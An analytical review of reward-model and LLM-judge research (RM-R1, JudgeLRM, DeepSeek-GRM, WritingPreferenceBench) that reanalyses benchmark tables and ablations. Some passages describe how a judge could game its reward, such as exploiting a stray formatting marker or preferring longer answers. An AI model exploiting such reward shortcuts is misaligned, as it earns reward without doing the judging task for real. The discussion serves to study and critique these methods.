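In one published example of what the traces can change, a user asks for the symptoms of sickle-cell disease. One response is a bare list of eleven symptoms, and the other explains seven. A 14B judge trained with GRPO alone weighted relevance at 40% and comprehensiveness and clarity at 30% each, then chose the list. RM-R1 weighted accuracy most heavily and chose the response with explanations. Chen and colleagues present this as the better judgment.

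RM-R1's reasons are partly wrong, though. It criticized the list for including vision loss, which it called untypical, but damage to the retina is a well-known complication of the disease. The list also includes jaundice and swollen hands and feet, two classic symptoms that the other response leaves out. RM-R1 did not question the other response's doubtful claim about dark patches on the hands and feet. *R-Align* (2026) criticizes this kind of training in general for not checking whether the reasoning is valid. In this example, the training would have rewarded the medical errors along with the verdict.

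### The training pairs

| Source | Pairs | Domain |
|---|---|---|
| Magpie Pro, Llama 3.1 version | 29,682 | Reasoning |
| Math-DPO-10K | 10,000 | Reasoning (math) |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 8,000 | Reasoning (code) |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | Chat, aimed at length bias |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | Chat |
| Magpie Pro | 2,030 | Chat |
| WildGuard | 6,709 | Safety |

Of the 72,146 training pairs, 47,682 (66%) are reasoning, 17,755 (25%) are chat and 6,709 (9%) are safety. RM-R1 therefore trains directly on safety and on about as many chat pairs as J1 had. The paper doesn't include a run on the reasoning pairs alone, so RM-R1's scores on chat and safety can't show transfer.

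Five of the seven sources come from a public collection released by Skywork AI. Chen and colleagues dropped about 30% of that collection, mostly math and code, after finding that the rejected responses in one source always contained a stray formatting marker and the chosen ones never did. A judge could have earned a perfect reward on those pairs by looking for the marker, and nothing in the reward would have revealed the problem.

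### Better at math, no better at chat

The table gives accuracy in percent. In each cell, the first figure is for the judge that started from an instruct model and the second for the one that started from an R1-distilled model.

| Test | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench math | 67.0 / 83.9 | 75.4 / 90.5 | 80.2 / 91.8 |
| RM-Bench code | 54.6 / 56.2 | 60.6 / 69.5 | 66.8 / 74.1 |
| RM-Bench safety | 92.6 / 85.3 | 93.6 / 94.1 | 93.9 / 95.4 |
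| RM-Bench chat | 66.6 / 64.0 | 75.6 / 71.8 | 75.3 / 74.2 |
| RewardBench math and code | 86.7 / 87.0 | 92.0 / 95.5 | 95.2 / 96.8 |
| RewardBench safety | 85.2 / 78.4 | 86.9 / 89.3 | 91.9 / 91.1 |
| RewardBench chat-hard | 74.6 / 66.2 | 80.5 / 79.4 | 83.1 / 80.3 |
| RewardBench chat | 94.1 / 88.9 | 93.6 / 91.3 | 95.3 / 95.3 |
| RMB | 66.4 / 55.1 | 69.2 / 68.5 | 73.0 / 69.8 |

On RM-Bench at 32B, the judge trained from the R1 start scores 11.6 points higher than the other judge on math, 7.3 higher on code and 1.5 higher on safety, but 1.1 lower on chat. Almost all of its 4.8-point overall lead comes from math and code. Averaged over chat and safety alone, it scores 84.8% and the other judge scores 84.6%. The pattern at 14B is similar.

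The small chat deficit means little by itself, since the split has only 129 prompts. But an advantage of more than 11 points in math came with no visible advantage in catching the planted factual errors in the chat pairs. Catching them probably depends more on knowledge than on reasoning.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lists JudgeBench scores for OpenAI's o3-mini at different levels of reasoning effort, and they support this explanation. Moving from low to high effort raised the model's accuracy from 69.4% to 89.8% on reasoning questions, but only from 63.0% to 67.5% on knowledge questions. The weights presumably stayed the same, so the extra thinking helped the model much more with working out answers than with knowing facts.

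RMB is the broadest test of open-ended answers in the table, and its 3.2-point gap at 32B is too large to be chance. Most of the gap comes from harmlessness. When the judge has to rank one harmless reply above every worse one in a list, the instruct start scores 68.2% and the R1 start 61.8%. The gap is 3.8 points on single harmlessness pairs, 1.6 on helpfulness lists and 0.9 on helpfulness pairs.

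This seems inconsistent with RM-Bench, where the R1 start scores slightly higher on safety. The results probably differ because RM-Bench only tests whether a judge can recognize when a model should refuse, while RMB also has it choose between harmless replies, which depends more on tact.

RMB's labels may also favor the instruct start because GPT-4 produced them from its own list of criteria, much as RM-R1 judges chat. A judge that works the same way could agree with GPT-4 more often without agreeing with people more often.

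The judges trained from the R1 start do seem less affected by style. On RM-Bench comparisons where the worse response has the plainer style, the 7B judge scores 79.2% from the instruct start and 75.9% from the R1 start. Where the worse response has the fancier style, those scores drop to 59.7% and 68.1%. At 32B the drops are 15.9 and 12.8 points. A judge that ignores headings and bold type would be useful for open-ended answers too. But these figures pool all four domains, and a judge that has solved a math problem can ignore the formatting, so the improvement may not extend to chat.

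### Differences beyond the starting point

At 32B, the instruct start had help from the teachers' traces and the prompt for writing criteria, while the R1 start had neither. These two aids mainly concern open-ended answers, where the R1 start lags. Reasoning training may have improved the R1 start's judgment of chat, and the lack of these aids may have hidden the improvement.

The ablations allow a closer comparison, at least on RewardBench. Chen and colleagues also trained the 32B instruct model with GRPO alone, using a plain prompt and no traces, which is nearly the same training the R1 start received. The reward included a point for correct formatting, but they report that rewarding format made no significant difference.

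| 32B judge | Chat | Chat-hard |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct model, untrained | 95.8 | 74.3 |
| Instruct start, GRPO alone | 92.5 | 81.5 |
| Instruct start, full RM-R1 training | 95.3 | 83.1 |
| R1 start, GRPO alone | 95.3 | 80.3 |

With GRPO alone, the R1 start leads by about ten pairs on chat and trails by about five on chat-hard. These differences are small enough to treat the two starts as equal, so part of the instruct start's lead on chat-hard came from the extra help. The R1 start still shows no clear advantage on open-ended answers, and the paper doesn't report the same comparison for RMB, where the gap is larger.

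Even then, the two starts differ in their earlier training, so comparing them does not show the same model before and after reasoning training. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025), a study of whether reasoning models know when they are right, notes that the Qwen2.5 instruct models had supervised training followed by general reinforcement learning, mainly for alignment. The R1-distilled models had only DeepSeek's 800,000 examples to imitate. An instruct model may therefore have learned what people like in an answer before its judge training. The R1 start also had some exposure to good chat answers, through the general examples in DeepSeek's data.

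Distillation may also have weakened the models' language skills. *Quantifying the Capability Boundary of DeepSeek Models* (2025) compared Qwen models before and after distillation from R1. Logical reasoning improved by 9.5% on average, but the 14B and 32B models got worse at understanding text, and the 14B model also got worse at generating it. A judge of open-ended answers has to understand them well, so worse text understanding could cancel a benefit from better reasoning.

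The R1 start trails the other start by 11.3 points on RMB at 7B, compared with 0.7 at 14B and 3.2 at 32B. The most obvious cause of the larger gap at 7B is the base model. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the distilled 7B model comes from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is specialized for mathematics, while the 14B and 32B models come from the ordinary Qwen2.5 base models. The 7B result is therefore weak evidence that imitating R1 makes a model worse at judging chat answers.

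A fairer test would take two copies of one base model, give both the same instruction tuning, and give one additional reinforcement learning on math and code. Both would then go through the same judge training with the same prompt. A smaller experiment would give the existing R1 start the teacher traces and the criteria prompt, then check whether its RMB score matches the other start's.

### What imitation and reinforcement learning each added

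GRPO alone lowered the instruct model's accuracy on RewardBench's plain chat split from 95.8% to 92.5%, while raising it on chat-hard by 7.2 points. The loss is 12 pairs out of 358, which is about as large a drop as chance could plausibly produce. If it is real, the judge may have become better at finding specific faults and worse at recognizing which of two answers was stronger overall. The gain on chat-hard fits this explanation, because many of its pairs involve missed instructions.

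Versions of the paper differ on how much the traces helped on chat-hard. In an early version, GRPO alone reaches 78.1%, and the other parts of the training add 5.0 points. In the version that Chen and colleagues published in 2026 at ICLR, a machine learning conference, GRPO alone reaches 81.5%, and the other parts add only 1.6 points. The early version also gives the finished 32B judge a RewardBench average of 92.9%, which Liu, Zeng and colleagues repeat, but the judge's scores on the four splits average 91.4%.

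Sorting requests by type helped mostly with math and code. In the early version, adding the sorting step to GRPO raised the math and code score from 90.6% to 95.8% and left chat-hard unchanged. This makes sense, because the judge now solved each problem before comparing the answers. Adding the traces then brought no further gain on math and code, where the score slipped to 95.2%.

Another set of ablations compares training on written reasoning with training on bare verdicts. All five judges below started from the 32B instruct model.

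| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only, about 9,000 pairs | 88.8 | 74.8 | 66.9 |
| Teachers' traces, about 9,000 pairs | 89.0 | 76.3 | 72.0 |
| Verdicts only, all pairs | 90.9 | 75.4 | 65.9 |
| Traces, then verdicts only, all pairs | 91.2 | 76.7 | 65.4 |
| Traces, then GRPO, all pairs | 91.4 | 79.1 | 73.0 |

When trained on all the pairs, the full-method judge beats the verdict-only judge by 7.1 points on RMB, 3.7 on RM-Bench and only 0.5 on RewardBench. The RMB result is the paper's best evidence that reasoning helps in judging open-ended answers, because RMB is broad and both judges trained on the same pairs.

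Little of the gain seems to come from reinforcement learning, though. The judge already scored 72.0% on RMB after imitating the traces, and GRPO added one point. On RM-Bench, which is half math and code, GRPO added 2.8 points. The large gain on RMB came from imitating assessments by o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could have taught the judge to share those models' preferences, to write criteria as they do, or both.

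Verdict-only training may also have made the judge worse. Chen and colleagues took the judge that had learned from the traces and trained it further on verdicts alone, and its RMB score fell from 72.0% to 65.4%. Qwen2-72B-Instruct, a larger and older model with no training as a judge, scores 72.3%, close to the full method's 73.0%. So the 7.1-point gap may partly reflect harm from verdict-only training. The gap also combines the effect of training with the effect of reasoning before judging, because a judge trained to output only a verdict writes nothing before it decides. Asking the verdict-only judge to reason first, or the full judge to answer at once, would help separate the two effects.

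Chen and colleagues give a theoretical argument for adding reinforcement learning after imitation. Suppose that a judge can follow either a sound rule or a shortcut, such as preferring the longer response, and that the two usually agree. The examples for imitation come from a filtered share $\alpha$ of cases, those with good judgments. Let the shortcut disagree with the sound rule in a share $\varepsilon$ of the filtered cases and a share $\lambda$ of the rest. Over all cases, the rate of disagreement is

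$$\delta = \alpha\varepsilon + (1-\alpha)\lambda$$

which is larger than $\varepsilon$ whenever $\lambda$ is. With invented values of $\alpha = 0.8$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 0.21$, the result is $\delta = 0.05$. Giving up the shortcut would then correct 1% of the cases that the judge sees during imitation, but 5% of those it meets in reinforcement learning. The incentive to give it up is five times as strong.

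The argument assumes that every label follows the sound rule. The pairs with the stray marker violate this assumption completely, because the shortcut predicts all their labels and reinforcement learning would reward a judge for using it. Labels on open-ended pairs can violate it more mildly. If raters tended to prefer longer answers, a judge would be rewarded for preferring them too, and more training would strengthen that preference.

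### Scalar models that score as well on safety

Chen and colleagues conclude that reasoning abilities are crucial for reward models. This conclusion can be checked against scalar models, which give a score without writing anything. The table shows RM-Bench accuracy in percent.

| Judge | Writes reasoning | Safety | Chat | Math | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | No | 95.7 | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 |
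| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | No | 94.8 | 66.3 | 65.6 | 56.8 |
| RM-R1 7B, instruct start | Yes | 92.6 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 54.6 |
| RM-R1 32B, instruct start | Yes | 93.9 | 75.3 | 80.2 | 66.8 |
| RM-R1 32B, R1 start | Yes | 95.4 | 74.2 | 91.8 | 74.1 |

INF-ORM, an 8B model that writes no reasoning, scores 93.6% on RewardBench's safety split, compared with 91.9% for the better of the two 32B RM-R1 judges, although it is about 31 points behind in math. Reasoning is evidently unnecessary for this kind of safety judgment. A model can learn from labelled examples which requests call for a refusal, so a high safety score is weak evidence that skill in math has carried over.

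RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, shows the same split between safety and math. In the results Liu and colleagues collected for their Skywork-Reward-V2 paper, the older 8B Skywork model leads Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on safety, 93.3% to 90.9%, but trails it on math, 62.8% to 81.1%.

The 8B Skywork scalar model and the 7B RM-R1 judge were trained on overlapping sets of preference pairs. They tie on RM-Bench at about 70%. Skywork leads on RMB by 69.3% to 66.4%, mostly because it scores higher on helpfulness. It also leads on RewardBench, but the RM-R1 paper flags possible contamination with test data there. At this size, written reasoning clearly helped only in math.

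The result is different for larger models. The 32B RM-R1 judge trained from an instruct model beats Skywork's 27B scalar model by 75.3% to 69.5% on RM-Bench's chat split and by 73.0% to 60.2% on RMB, which consists mostly of open-ended requests. Much of the RMB lead depends on the Skywork version. Liu and colleagues report 69.4% for the second version, which would still leave RM-R1 ahead by 3.6 points. The two judges have different base models, so the lead may reflect a better base as much as the reasoning.

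*Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) removes the difference in base models by training two versions of Qwen3-4B, one to judge fast, without long reasoning, and one to reason slowly first. The slow version scored 90.5% on RewardBench, compared with 85.9% for the fast one, and 84.6% on RM-Bench, compared with 77.7%. On JudgeBench the gap was 2.4 points. Reasoning helps when the base model is the same, but these are overall scores from benchmarks with a lot of math and code, so they don't show how much the judging of chat responses improved.

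Preference data can make a larger difference than reasoning. Liu and colleagues trained Skywork-Reward-V2, a series of scalar models, on 26 million curated preference pairs, about 360 times as many as RM-R1 had. Their 8B Llama model scores 92.8% on RM-Bench and 86.4% on RMB, while the best RM-R1 results are 83.9% and 73.0%. *Skill-RM* (2026) tested the 32B RM-R1 model with the R1 start on two benchmarks missing from the RM-R1 paper. That model scored 71.0% on RewardBench 2 and 56.1% on JudgeBench, compared with 84.1% and 80.0% for the scalar model. The JudgeBench result is surprising, because a model with the R1 start should be good at questions with an answer key. Position bias, which scalar models don't have, may account for part of the gap.

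The quality of the data mattered as well as the quantity. In an early round of data collection, Liu and colleagues found that pairs filtered by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while pairs checked by people raised it by 2.3 points. The people had guidelines for each prompt and could use search engines and other tools.

The 8B model also predicts 77.3% of PPE's user votes, compared with 68.3% for the best judge in the J1 paper, so noise in the votes may limit judges less than the J1 result suggested. Qwen3-8B reached only 70.6% with the same training, so the base model matters too. The training pairs also come from public collections that could overlap with the votes. If the 77.3% holds up, J1 and the distilled Llama judges could have improved by about ten points on users' votes, but reasoning training at 70B produced almost none of that improvement.

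## JudgeLRM: a judge trained on GPT-4's scores

J1 and RM-R1 learned from labels that only mark which response is better. JudgeLRM, a pair of judges from the National University of Singapore, learned to match numerical scores that GPT-4 gave to answers on general tasks. Its training has no separate stage on math or code, so it can't show whether such training transfers to judging. It is relevant because Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *JudgeLRM* that judging is itself a reasoning task and that reinforcement learning helps most where a judgment takes the most reasoning. JudgeLRM does agree well with people, but the evidence for their argument is weak.

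### GPT-4's scores as the answer key

*JudgeLRM* trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as judges with GRPO, in one pass over 100,000 examples. The examples come from the earlier *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023), which took tasks from public collections such as Alpaca-GPT4 and ShareGPT, gathered answers from 11 open models, and had GPT-4 score each answer in a pair from 1 to 10 and explain its scores. JudgeLM learned to imitate both the scores and the explanations. JudgeLRM trains on the scores alone and has to develop its own reasoning, so it can't copy GPT-4's arguments, though it can still pick up GPT-4's preferences.

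GPT-4's scores are not very stable. Zhu and colleagues also had GPT-4 score each pair with a reference answer in the prompt, and its scores and judgments changed for most pairs. A change from 8 to 7 often doesn't change the order of the two answers, but JudgeLRM's reward depends on the scores as well as the order.

Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the judge's scores, $s_1^*$ and $s_2^*$ GPT-4's scores, and $d = |s_1-s_1^*| + |s_2-s_2^*|$ the total distance between them. The reward is a sum of four parts:

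$$r = r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{order}} + r_{\text{close}} + r_{\text{conf}}$$

The format part is 1 for correct formatting, −0.5 for a score outside the range and −1 for severe errors. The parts for order and closeness are

$$r_{\text{order}} = \begin{cases} 2 & \text{if } \mathrm{sgn}(s_1-s_2) = \mathrm{sgn}(s_1^*-s_2^*) \\ -1.5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$$r_{\text{close}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } d = 0 \\ 0.6 & \text{if the order is right and } 0 < d \le 2 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

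The confidence part adds 0.2 when the order is right and the judge's two scores lie at least as far apart as GPT-4's.

In one published example, a user asks how to get an ex-boyfriend back. The first response is sympathetic, declines to give relationship advice and suggests talking to a friend or a counselor. The second contradicts itself and ends up advertising a dating site. GPT-4 scored them 8 and 4, and the 3B JudgeLRM scored them 7 and 3. The table gives the reward for JudgeLRM's judgment and for some alternatives.

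| Scores | Format | Order | Closeness | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| 7 and 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| 10 and 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| 6 and 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 4 and 8 | 1 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

The judge settled on "around 6" and "maybe 3" in its written reasoning, but then gave scores of 7 and 3. The reward doesn't depend on the reasoning, so the unexplained extra point still raised it by 0.8. The confidence part of the reward favors a wide gap between the scores, which has little to do with certainty. An exaggerated 10 and 1 gets a higher reward than 6 and 3, even though 6 and 3 is closer to GPT-4's scores.

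GRPO makes these small differences matter on easy pairs. J1 learns nothing from a pair when all its sampled verdicts are right, but JudgeLRM still can. Suppose it samples three judgments of the same pair, with scores of 8 and 4, 7 and 3, and 6 and 3. All three prefer the right response, but their advantages are +1.07, +0.27 and −1.34. Training makes the third judgment less likely even though its verdict is correct, so on such pairs the judge is mostly learning to reproduce GPT-4's scores.

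### Agreement with people

*PandaLM* (2023) is the more informative of the paper's two tests because people labelled its roughly 1,000 pairs as wins, losses or ties. Chen and colleagues report F1, which combines precision (how often the judge is right when it gives a particular verdict) with recall (how often it gives that verdict when it should). They appear from the published figures to have averaged separate F1 scores for wins, losses and ties. Ties would then count for a third of the score, although they make up only about a tenth of the test.

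| Judge | Agreement | F1 | F1 without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untrained | 63.96 | 59.81 | 74.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, supervised fine-tuning | 73.57 | 67.98 | not reported |
| JudgeLRM-7B | 78.28 | 75.05 | 83.47 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.67 | 72.48 | 83.38 |

The training worked, raising F1 by 15 points over the untrained model, or by 9 points with ties left out. JudgeLRM's lead over DeepSeek-R1 is much smaller, at 2.57 points (the abstract says 2.79), and it shrinks to 0.09 without ties. R1 also agreed with people slightly more often. JudgeLRM is better than R1 at recognizing when people would call a tie, which it could have learned from how often GPT-4 gives equal scores.

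In an ablation, removing the closeness and confidence rewards lowered F1 from 75.05 to 70.36 on the full test, but only from 83.47 to 82.44 when ties were excluded. Training the judge to match GPT-4's scores seems to help mainly with ties.

JudgeLRM also compares reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which the same Qwen model imitates the JudgeLM data. On pairs that GPT-4 labelled, reinforcement learning raised agreement with GPT-4 by only 0.1 points over fine-tuning at 3B and 1.7 points at 7B. On PandaLM, a set of new pairs labelled by people, the advantage was 7.1 points at 3B and 4.7 at 7B.

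The reason could be the training method, the written reasoning or both. JudgeLM's format puts the scores before the explanation, so the explanation can't affect the verdict. In one example, the two responses are study notes on US history. One repeats vague phrases and dates the country's founding to 1775, while the other lists correctly dated events. The fine-tuned judge gave both a 5 and then tried to explain the tie. JudgeLRM wrote its reasoning first, identified the wrong date and gave them 2 and 9, in line with all three human annotators. A fairer comparison would fine-tune a judge on reasoning that comes before the scores.

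PandaLM is also a fairly easy test of taste. Its responses come from five models of about 7 billion parameters, such as LLaMA-7B and Pythia-6.9B, which could fail badly, as the history notes show. The annotators agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.85 to 0.88. People rarely agree that well when two competent answers differ only in style. GPT-4 is also a low baseline. Its agreement of 66.47%, taken from an earlier paper, is below the 68.50% of the untrained 3B Qwen model, so the claim that JudgeLRM-3B surpasses GPT-4 means little.

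Training made JudgeLRM more consistent. The 7B judge kept its verdict 84.5% of the time when the two responses swapped places, up from 77.1% for the untrained model. But its lean toward one position grew, although Chen and colleagues call it more balanced. Before training, verdicts that changed favored the first response by 3.0 points, and afterwards they favored the second by 4.7.

### Five categories and two trend lines

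Chen and colleagues base their argument that judging needs reasoning on a breakdown of PandaLM by the kind of app that inspired each task. They had a language model rate, from 1 to 10, how much reasoning it takes to judge each pair, and counted pairs that scored 5 or more as needing reasoning. They then compared each category's share of such pairs with its gains in F1. The last row below gives the slope of a straight line fitted to the five points, which is the change in the F1 gain for each extra percentage point of pairs that need reasoning.

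| Category | Pairs | Needs reasoning | Fine-tuned minus untrained | JudgeLRM minus fine-tuned | JudgeLRM minus untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office productivity | 105 | 6.7% | +15.2 | 0.0 | +15.2 |
| Social and professional networking | 104 | 11.5% | +8.4 | +1.7 | +10.1 |
| Search and information | 108 | 18.5% | +14.1 | +2.3 | +16.4 |
| Everyday life | 190 | 24.2% | +3.6 | +4.3 | +7.9 |
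| Entertainment and media | 195 | 28.7% | +5.6 | +4.5 | +10.1 |
| Slope | | | −0.41 | +0.20 | −0.21 |

Gains from supervised fine-tuning shrink as the share of reasoning-heavy pairs grows, while the further gains from reinforcement learning rise. The line fitted to the reinforcement learning gains has an $R^2$ of 0.95.

The paper is inconsistent about the baseline for the rising line. The graph's caption gives it as the fine-tuned model, while the text gives it as JudgeLRM's untrained base model. The published scores reproduce the slope of 0.20 only with the fine-tuned model. Against the untrained model, the slope is −0.21, so the total benefit of JudgeLRM's training tends to be smaller in categories with more reasoning-heavy pairs, which is nearly the opposite of what the text claims.

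The two published trends also aren't independent, because the fine-tuned model's score is added in the first comparison and subtracted in the second. If that model happened to score too high on the office tasks, its own gain there looks too big and JudgeLRM's further gain too small, which pushes both trends in the published directions.

Chance could easily produce a slope of this size. If we assume that only one of the two judges is right on 15% of the pairs in each category, sampling noise alone would give the slope a standard error of about 0.19, almost as large as the slope itself. The close fit doesn't remove this problem, because it measures how near the five points lie to a line, not how uncertain each point is.

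The ratings of how much reasoning each pair needs are also questionable. One pair offers x = 2 and x = 0 as solutions to x³ − 4x² + 6x − 24 = 0. The rating model gave it a 3 on the grounds that x = 2 is obviously correct and little reasoning is necessary. Both answers are wrong, since the only real solution is x = 4, and the human annotators correctly called it a tie. The history notes got a 7, although one response is plainly terrible. Even if the ratings were sound, only about a fifth of the 702 pairs reached the threshold, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that judging is fundamentally reasoning-intensive.

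Results from a few smaller groups of tasks suggest instead that the gains are larger in math. On tasks linked to Wolfram Alpha, a calculation and reference tool, JudgeLRM got 21 of 35 pairs right, and the fine-tuned judge got 17. On tasks linked to the writing tool Grammarly, JudgeLRM got 23 of 30 right, and the fine-tuned judge got 22. These samples are tiny and were selected by the researchers, but they fit the pattern in earlier cases better than the category graph does.

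### Chat and safety scores from another team

The JudgeLRM paper tests its judges only on JudgeLM and PandaLM and reports no separate results for chat or safety. The best source for those results is the RM-R1 paper, in which a different group, also Chen and colleagues, ran JudgeLRM on RewardBench and RM-Bench. They don't state which size they ran, but the 7B version is more likely. RM-R1's 7B judge trained from an instruct model is a useful comparison because it starts from the same Qwen model as JudgeLRM's 7B version.

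| Split | JudgeLRM | RM-R1 7B, instruct start |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench chat | 92.9 | 94.1 |
| RewardBench chat-hard | 56.4 | 74.6 |
| RewardBench safety | 78.2 | 85.2 |
| RewardBench math and code | 73.6 | 86.7 |
| RM-Bench chat | 59.9 | 66.6 |
| RM-Bench safety | 87.3 | 92.6 |
| RM-Bench math | 59.9 | 67.0 |
| RM-Bench code | 51.9 | 54.6 |

JudgeLRM nearly matches RM-R1 on plain chat, where most pairs contain a strong answer and a weak one, much like the pairs it was trained on. It does far worse on chat-hard, where it scores 56.4%, only modestly better than guessing. Learning to reason before giving a verdict evidently didn't teach it to notice when a polished answer addresses the wrong question. Its training data, which paired answers from 2023 models at random, would seldom include such answers, whereas J1's training pairs were designed around them.

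These scores show that a judge can agree with people on 78% of PandaLM's pairs and still be poor at chat-hard, math and code. The table has no result for the untrained Qwen model, so we can't tell from it how much JudgeLRM's training helped.

### DeepSeek-GRM

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, another judge trained by reinforcement learning on general preference data. The main version is built on Google's Gemma-2-27B. The judge writes principles for the prompt, critiques each response against them and scores each from 1 to 10. When there are several responses, the reward is +1 if the best one gets the highest score and −1 otherwise, so the judge doesn't have to match exact reference scores. Reinforcement learning used 237,000 examples, including chat preferences and some math pairs with known answers.

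| RewardBench split | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94.7 | 94.1 |
| Chat-hard | 77.2 | 78.3 |
| Safety | 87.0 | 88.0 |
| Math and code | 79.2 | 83.8 |

After training, JudgeLRM is weaker on math and code than on safety, the opposite of the pattern in the R1-based RM-R1 judges. But math and code is the only split where reinforcement learning clearly improved its results, which changed by only two to seven pairs on each of the other three splits.

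The gain on RewardBench's math pairs may partly come from the judge getting better at recognizing human writing rather than at judging math. On PPE's correctness pairs, where both answers come from the same model, accuracy rose only from 59.6% to 59.8%. Accuracy on RMB, which covers a broad range of open-ended requests, rose from 67.0% to 69.0%, so in this case training on general preferences helped more with open-ended answers than with PPE's checkable ones.

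Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their judge trails scalar models on checkable tasks and suggest it needs stronger reasoning to examine the responses properly. When they put a reference answer in the prompt, its accuracy on PPE correctness rose to 91.6%. The judge could compare answers well enough but often couldn't work out the right one on its own.

The JudgeLRM team also tested DeepSeek-R1 on 300 RewardBench pairs. It scored 95.6% on math and code but only 73.3% on safety and 73.7% on chat-hard, and they concluded that long reasoning doesn't much improve a general-purpose judge. But Whitehouse and colleagues measured the same model at 86.4% on safety and 83.6% on chat-hard. The two teams used different prompts, and a proportional sample of 300 would contain only about 75 safety pairs, which gives a standard error of roughly five points. R1's low safety score may therefore be due as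 much to the prompt and the small sample as to the model.

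## Judging creative writing when both texts are free of errors

In most of the benchmarks so far, a judge can do well by finding a mistake in one of the two responses. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces WritingPreferenceBench to prevent this. Its 1,800 pairs of texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese, are meant to differ only in creativity, style and emotional effect. In its best-known result, one RM-R1 judge scores 81.8% in English, while general-purpose models average 53.9% over both languages. Another team reran the same judge and got 59.8%. With the lower figure, the benchmark offers little evidence that reasoning makes a judge better at assessing these qualities.

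### Removing the checkable flaws

Two creative writing instructors drafted short plans for tasks in 51 categories, including fairy tales, slogans, eulogies and product manuals, and Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded the plans into full prompts. One prompt asks for a poem about a grandmother's broken refrigerator, now used as a cupboard, with an old shopping list still on its door. Twenty models wrote five texts for each prompt. An automatic filter discarded about 15% of the texts for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear violations of the prompt.

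Eleven trained annotators scored the remaining texts from 0 to 3, where 3 means creative enough to publish and 2 means competent but predictable. Ying and colleagues kept a pair if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text, the scores were at least one point apart, and the lengths did not differ too much.

The two-of-three rule is a weak filter because three annotators who never call a tie always produce a majority. The score gap probably does more to exclude doubtful pairs. The paper doesn't report how often all three annotators agreed, so it is unclear how high a perfect judge could score.

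The preferred and rejected texts are only loosely matched for length. In English, the preferred texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, although the medians are closer, at about 962 and 792. A judge that always picked the longer text might beat chance, but Ying and colleagues don't report that baseline.

Some visible flaws probably remain too. Under the scoring guide, a text that scores 1 has significant issues, such as awkward word choice or a rigid template. The median rejected text scored 2 in English but only 1 in Chinese, so the Chinese pairs may be a less pure test of taste.

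### General models as judges

Ying and colleagues asked 14 general models to pick the better text in each pair. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of them.

| Judge | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | 68.7 | 62.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.7 | 62.7 |
| Claude 4 Opus, thinking | 61.0 | 56.0 |
| o4-mini | 56.6 | 43.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.3 | 52.0 |
| o3, high effort | 48.1 | 42.0 |

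Some judges' scores differed from chance, although Ying and colleagues call the 53.9% average indistinguishable from it. Guessing on 1,200 pairs gives a standard error of 1.4 points, so the top three judges clearly did better than guessing in English. In Chinese, o3 scored about four standard errors below 50%, so it must have consistently favored either the kind of text that the annotators rejected or one position in the prompt. The paper doesn't mention swapping or randomizing the order of the texts, so position bias could have distorted any of these scores.

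The judges and the annotators also worked from different instructions. For scripts, the annotators' guide covers stage directions, sound effects and props, while the judges were told only to consider creativity, style and emotional resonance. Thirteen of the 14 judges scored below 50% on the 23 pairs of English scripts. This is only a small sample, but so many low scores suggest that the judges were applying a different standard rather than guessing.

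To measure whether reasoning helps, Ying and colleagues correlated reasoning ability with accuracy and got 0.08. They don't explain the calculation, but simply dividing the models into two groups comes close to reproducing it. If $M_1$ and $M_0$ are the average English scores of reasoning and standard models, $s$ is the standard deviation of all the scores and $q$ is the share of reasoning models, the correlation is

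$$r = \frac{M_1 - M_0}{s}\sqrt{q(1-q)} = \frac{56.3 - 55.1}{6.5}\sqrt{\frac{5}{14}\cdot\frac{9}{14}} \approx 0.09$$

The five reasoning models here are o3 and the four with "thinking" in their names. Ying and colleagues list DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro as standard models, although all three reason before they answer. The project page for WritingPreferenceBench labels DeepSeek-R1 a reasoning model but still calls Gemini 2.5 Pro standard. Moving all three to the reasoning group raises the correlation to 0.20.

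Neither value means much with only 14 models. The 95% interval around 0.08 runs from about −0.47 to +0.59, so reasoning could help a good deal or hurt. The models also differ in size, maker and preference training, any of which could hide an effect of reasoning.

### RM-R1 and the figure of 81.8%

The benchmark's strongest apparent evidence for reasoning comes from RM-R1. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports new scores for two RM-R1 judges alongside those for its own judge. The table compares the new RM-R1 scores with the original ones, in percent.

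| Judge | English, original | English, re-run | Chinese, original |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-R1 7B, instruct start | 81.8 | 59.8 | 73.3 |
| RM-R1 7B, R1 start | 56.8 | 57.4 | 50.3 |
| RM-R1 14B, R1 start | 62.5 | not tested | 62.6 |
| RM-Mistral-7B, scalar | 62.6 | not tested | 55.6 |

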